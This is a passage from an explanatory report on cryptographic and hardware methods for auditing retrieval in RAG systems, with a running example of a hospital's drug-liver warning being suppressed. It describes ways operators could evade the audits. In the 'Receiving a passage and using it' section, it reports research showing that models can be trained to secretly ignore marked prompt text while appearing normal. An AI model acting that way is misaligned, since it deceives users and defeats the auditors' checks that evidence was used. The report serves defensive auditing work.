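Anyone with a full copy of the corpus could check a ranking by repeating the search, but operators often can't share one because the documents are private or under licence. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the private inputs. Here, the checker sees the question's embedding, the root and the returned list, while the rest of the corpus stays hidden.

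To make such a proof, the operator has to express the search as a fixed set of equations. Comparing the question with every passage would be simple to express but far too long, since a million passages with 768 numbers in each embedding would require 768 million multiplications. Search engines avoid this work with approximate search, which examines only the most promising part of the corpus. However, approximate search makes choices along the way that are hard to express as fixed equations.

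Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, give a small example. Suppose a program computes either x₀ or x₁, depending on a private value b, and returns the result y. The equations are:

b(b − 1) = 0

y = (1 − b)x₀ + b·x₁

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the second selects the matching result. An ordinary program would compute only the result it needs, but the equations require both results. A search makes thousands of such choices, so translating it directly into equations produces an enormous system.

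V3DB uses a kind of approximate search that divides the corpus into clusters of similar passages. The search finds the clusters whose centres are closest to the question, uses compressed embeddings to estimate the distance from the question to each passage in those clusters, and returns the k closest passages. V3DB adds empty slots to the clusters until they all have the same number of slots, so every search is the same size. The operator commits to the cluster centres, all the slots and the compression tables.

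Using the equations to sort the passages by distance would take a lot of computation, so the operator sorts them outside the proof and supplies the result. The equations then check that the sorted list has the same entries as the original and that no passage outside the top k is closer than any passage in it.

The check for matching entries uses a random number α, chosen after the operator has fixed both lists. Suppose the original distances are 5, 2 and 9, and α is 10. Subtracting each distance from α and multiplying the results gives 5 × 8 × 1 = 40. The correctly sorted list, 2, 5, 9, also gives 8 × 5 × 1 = 40. If the operator changes the 2 to a 3, the product is 7 × 5 × 1 = 35 and the check fails. In real proofs, α comes from such a large range that a false list would almost never pass.

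This shortcut cut the time for the largest comparison from 527 to 24 seconds. Generating the proof still took 447 GiB of memory, even though the index in that test had only 65,536 slots. The proof was 249 kB, and checking it took about a hundredth of a second.

### Proof times and accuracy

Clusters limit accuracy because the best passage may be in a cluster the search skips. Many search engines instead use a graph that links each embedding to others nearby. The search follows links towards the question's embedding and keeps a list of the best candidates so far. Graph search usually finds closer matches, but it is harder to express as fixed equations because the number of steps varies with the question.

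*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) gives every graph search the same maximum number of steps. It pads shorter searches with idle steps and stops longer ones at the limit, keeping the best candidates found so far. The operator does the computation-heavy preparation of the whole index once, so the time for each proof depends on the number of steps, not the size of the corpus. When the limit was high enough for 95% of searches, the rate at which Atlas found the closest match was within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary graph search on the collections with whole-number embeddings.

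The table compares Atlas with V3DB and two other cluster-based systems, *VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) and *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The hardware and accuracy settings differ, so small differences in the results mean little.

| System | Collection | Time to prove one search | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB | 1 million image embeddings, 128 numbers each | 6.4 to 29.2 seconds | About 0.01 seconds, in smaller tests |
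| VeriRAG | 37 GB dataset | 96 seconds | 3 seconds |
| VERIF | 32 million image embeddings | 5.9 seconds | 0.6 to 1.5 seconds |
| VERIF | 8 million Cohere embeddings, 768 numbers each | 11.6 seconds | 0.6 to 1.5 seconds |
| Atlas | 1 million image embeddings, 128 numbers each | 0.8 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| Atlas | 100 million image embeddings, 128 numbers each | 2.0 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Atlas | 1 million image embeddings, 960 numbers each | 36.7 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

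Atlas's proofs are also small, at 16.5 kB for both collections with 128 numbers per embedding. Atlas would be slower for documents than in those two rows, because text embeddings are usually longer. In a complete RAG system, the most accurate setting took 13.3 seconds per question. Shortening the embeddings to 128 numbers cut this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100.

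The systems also differ in how accurate their proven searches are. With its more accurate setting, V3DB ranked the closest of a million image embeddings first for 50.4% of queries. An ordinary search with the same kind of compression did so for 50.3%, so the compression reduced accuracy a lot, while making the search provable had almost no effect. All the Atlas settings in the table found the closest match more than 90% of the time.

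At 13.3 seconds per proof, proving a million answers a day would still keep about 154 servers busy around the clock. V3DB's operator therefore makes a proof only when someone challenges a result. If an operator tampered with 1% of its searches, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one, and those proofs would take just over an hour on one server.

This works only if the operator signs each list when returning it, so that it can't substitute another list later, and doesn't know which searches the auditor will challenge. V3DB doesn't prevent the operator from refusing to produce a proof, so an auditor should count a refusal as a failure.

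### What a valid ranking proof can hide

Suppose an operator deletes passages A and B, the two warnings, and then commits to the remaining corpus. The top three passages for the liver question are now C, D and E. The Merkle proofs show that all three belong to the committed corpus, and the ranking proof shows that the search was correct, so every check passes despite the deletion.

An operator can also hide a passage without deleting it. The systems above prove that a search followed the committed index, but not that the operator built the index properly. The operator could store the hospital's report with the embedding of a page about gardening, or build a graph with no links leading to the report. The report would pass a membership check but never appear in the results for a question about the liver. To detect this, an auditor can pick random documents, recompute their embeddings with the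 published embedding model and compare them with the committed ones. The auditor can also search for a document's own text and check that the document appears at or near the top of the results.

The operator can also alter the question. V3DB's proof starts from the question's embedding and doesn't show that the embedding came from the user's words. If the operator changes "Does Tarvelin damage the liver?" to "What are the benefits of Tarvelin?", it can produce a valid proof for the wrong search. A user who has the embedding model can check for this by computing the embedding of the original question and comparing it with the one used in the proof. In a system with a reranker, the proof would also have to cover the reranking, because the search alone doesn't determine which passages reach the model.

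A proof also does not correct a biased scoring model. The retrievers that Fayyaz and colleagues tested preferred a text that repeated a game's title to one that named its publisher, and a ranking proof would confirm that they had chosen correctly by their own scores. Planted passages that closely match a question are also retrieved correctly under the rules. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) call the property proved by *zkRAG*, another proof system for graph search, "service consistency". This is a better name than "correct retrieval" because the proof shows only that the service ran the agreed search on the committed data.

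### Encrypted stores and expert committees

Some other designs for secure or trustworthy retrieval protect against different people. SAG, presented in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025), encrypts private passages and their embeddings before storing them. When the right user logs in, the system decrypts them and searches them together with a public collection. Each public passage carries a code computed from its text, its embedding and a secret key. If someone changes the stored passage, the code no longer matches and the system rejects the change.

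SAG is useful against an intruder who gets into the database but offers little protection against the operator. The administrator holds the key for the public passages, and so can change a passage and compute a new code. An outsider can't check the codes without that key. A false document also passes the check if it was already in place when the administrator computed its code. The security proof assumes that special hardware protects the keys while the system is running, so relying on SAG also means trusting a chip maker.

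In TrustRAG, a committee of experts scores documents before the system uses them. Zero-knowledge proofs show that each score came from an authorised member and was in the allowed range, without revealing who gave which score. The committee's computers then combine the hidden scores into one trust score per document. The system stores hashes of the documents and scores on blockchains, shared records that no single participant can secretly change, so anyone can repeat the ranking and compare the result.

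This prevents one administrator from secretly changing a score, but only if enough of the committee is honest. If most of the experts reviewing Tarvelin worked for its manufacturer, they could give the hospital's report a low score, and every proof would still be valid. Liu and colleagues state that a score reflects the committee's endorsement, not the truth. Their design could suit a medical society that already has a trusted panel, but it adds much less for a company that would choose the panel itself.

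### Showing that the model received the passages

A ranking proof covers the search, but an operator could still replace a passage before building the prompt. Attested hardware can cover the steps between the search and the prompt. The processor runs a program in an isolated area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the processor hashes the software it loads and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that the user can trace to the manufacturer. The user compares that hash with the hash of a program that auditors have read.

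If this program runs the search, builds the prompt and calls the model in the same protected environment, one report can support claims about both how documents were ranked and what was delivered to the model. The program also has to check the corpus against the published root when it starts, because a report on the software doesn't identify documents loaded later. For each answer, it could sign a hash of the finished prompt so an auditor could later confirm exactly what the model received.

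Protected hardware adds little overhead compared with a zero-knowledge proof. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted connection between a protected processor and a protected graphics chip slowed a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the whole attestation took about 1.2 seconds in its own tests. Microsoft and Google already sell cloud services of this kind. But the protection has to run all the time, whereas V3DB's operator generates a proof only when someone asks for one.

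The main weakness is physical access. The survey reports that hardware makers have moved towards designs with very low overhead, even though these are less resistant to physical attacks. An operator that runs its own servers has physical access to them, and the auditor doesn't trust the operator. Renting the machines from a separate cloud company reduces this problem, but the auditor then has to trust that company and the chip maker. Attestation also shows only which program ran. That program could include a block-list, so someone still has to read it.

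Cryptography can prove delivery without special hardware, but so far only for small models. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves both a model's computation and the results it received from outside tools. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, a proof for a record of 512 tokens took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes in total. Checking it took 0.42 seconds. For today's much larger models, attested hardware is more practical.

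zkAgent can also use zkTLS, which proves that data came from a particular web server over an encrypted connection. An operator could use this to establish the origin of a regulator's page that nobody had signed. The proof would show what the server sent that day, which is weaker than a signature because the server could have been hacked.

### Receiving a passage and using it

A model can receive a passage without using it. In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) showed that models can learn in training to ignore marked text in their prompts while otherwise behaving normally. An operator of such a model could prove the origin, membership, ranking and delivery of the hospital's warning even though the warning had no effect on the answer.

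Attested hardware can confirm that every user gets the same model, but not that the model treats its evidence fairly. The auditor has to test this by changing the prompt and asking again. Removing one passage at a time, as the tracing methods described earlier do, can miss the influence of passages that support the same claim. If A and B both warn about liver damage, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged, because the other still supports it. The auditor should also remove both together.

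Changing a detail gives clearer evidence than removing a passage. In a test copy, the auditor can change the hospital's reported rate of liver injury from 3% to 11% and ask the model for the rate. If the answer changes to 11%, the model used the passage. If it stays at 3%, the model may be relying on its training, another passage or an instruction to ignore the hospital. Running the same test on the manufacturer's pages shows whether the model treats the two sources alike.

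The test has to use passages as the live system delivers them, including any labels and markings, because a clean copy might leave out whatever causes the model to ignore the text. The auditor also needs to run each version several times, so the result is a statistical estimate for the questions tested. No method can yet prove that a large model used a passage in an individual answer.

### Public logs and missing documents

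Completeness is the claim that matters most for a censored corpus, and Certificate Transparency, a system for protecting websites, offers a partial model. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser relies on a certificate in which an approved company vouches for the site's identity. In 2011, attackers broke into one such company, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. In response to failures like this, certificate companies now record certificates in public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without evidence of logging. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested.

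The logs are append-only, so anyone can add entries but nobody can change or delete old ones unnoticed. Each log is a Merkle tree, and its operator can prove that a new version contains all of the previous one. Outside monitors compare the roots they receive to check that the operator shows everyone the same version.

A RAG operator could use the same kind of log for the roots of its corpus. V3DB needs something like this, because its proofs don't show which root is current. Without a shared record, the operator could give an auditor the root of a full corpus and give users answers from a censored one. The log could also record each change to the filters, the embedding model and k.

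Suppose the January corpus includes the hospital registry and the March corpus doesn't. The hospital has kept its Merkle proof from January, so it can show that its report was once there. It then asks the operator for a proof from March. If the operator sorts the documents in the tree by hash, it can prove that the report is absent by showing two neighbouring entries whose hashes fall on either side of the report's hash, so it can't refuse the request by claiming that absence is impossible to prove. In a corpus of about a million documents, the proof takes at most 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes.

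The operator would then have to explain the removal. If it keeps the log of rejected documents described earlier, the report should have an entry there. If the log must stay private, the operator can publish the log's root, so that it can't secretly edit the entries before an auditor sees them.

The comparison with certificates doesn't hold for documents that the operator never collected. Certificate companies have a strong reason to record everything, because a browser can reject a certificate that isn't in a log. But readers can't reject an answer for lacking a document they have never heard of, so an operator can leave out the hospital's report by never fetching it, and there will be no removal to record.

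Detecting omissions requires a list from someone other than the operator. Suppose the drug regulator publishes a signed list of all 412 of its safety notices, and a monitor asks the operator to prove whether each one is in the corpus. If the operator proves that 409 are present and 3 are absent, it has to account for those 3. TrustRAG limits its guarantee in the same way, covering only omissions from a set of sources that everyone agreed on beforehand.

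An operator can therefore prove completeness only for collections with a known boundary, such as a regulator's notices, a court's judgments or a company's current safety manuals. Nobody can list every web page that bears on whether Tarvelin harms the liver, so the outside tests described earlier are still necessary for the open web. The most an operator can prove there is that it included certain named collections in full. That would still be valuable for a drug assistant, because most official warnings appear in those collections.

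Monitors also need a reason to check the log. Banks watch certificate logs because a false certificate could cost them money. A newspaper or regulator might watch for its own documents, but a small patient group probably won't, so a log could protect large publishers better than small ones. Operators could reduce this imbalance by offering a simple page where anyone can enter an address and get a proof that the document is present or absent.

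### What EU law requires search services to disclose

In the EU, search engines already have to explain how they rank websites. Article 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires them to publish a plain description of the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance, and to keep it up to date. If websites can pay to influence their position, the description must cover this and its effects. The EU's official legal site listed the regulation as in force in May 2026.

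Under the same article, a search engine that changes a ranking or delists a website after someone else's complaint must let the website's owner inspect that complaint. This would help the hospital if the manufacturer had asked for the report to be removed, but this duty doesn't cover a block that the search engine chose on its own. The regulation also concerns services that search the web in general, so it wouldn't apply to an assistant that searches a hospital's own files.

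On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It had reported 159 million (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The 2019 regulation defines a search engine in almost the same words, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that ChatGPT falls outside that definition, though the Commission's decision doesn't formally settle the question.

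OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* reports that the company will have to describe how it reduces risks and disclose more about its advertising, algorithm design and moderation decisions. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Designated services must also undergo yearly independent audits and give approved researchers access to some of their data. Auditors and researchers could then ask for exclusion lists and ranking logs, which outsiders can't otherwise obtain.

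These duties concern how a service works in general, and don't require it to tell a reader which documents it left out of a particular answer or to publish a commitment to its corpus. A buyer such as a hospital could use its contract to require the operator to log a new root whenever the corpus changes, include every notice on the regulator's list, sign each set of retrieved passages and answer random challenges within a week. The contract should also say what happens if the operator fails to produce a proof, because none of the systems described here can force it to.
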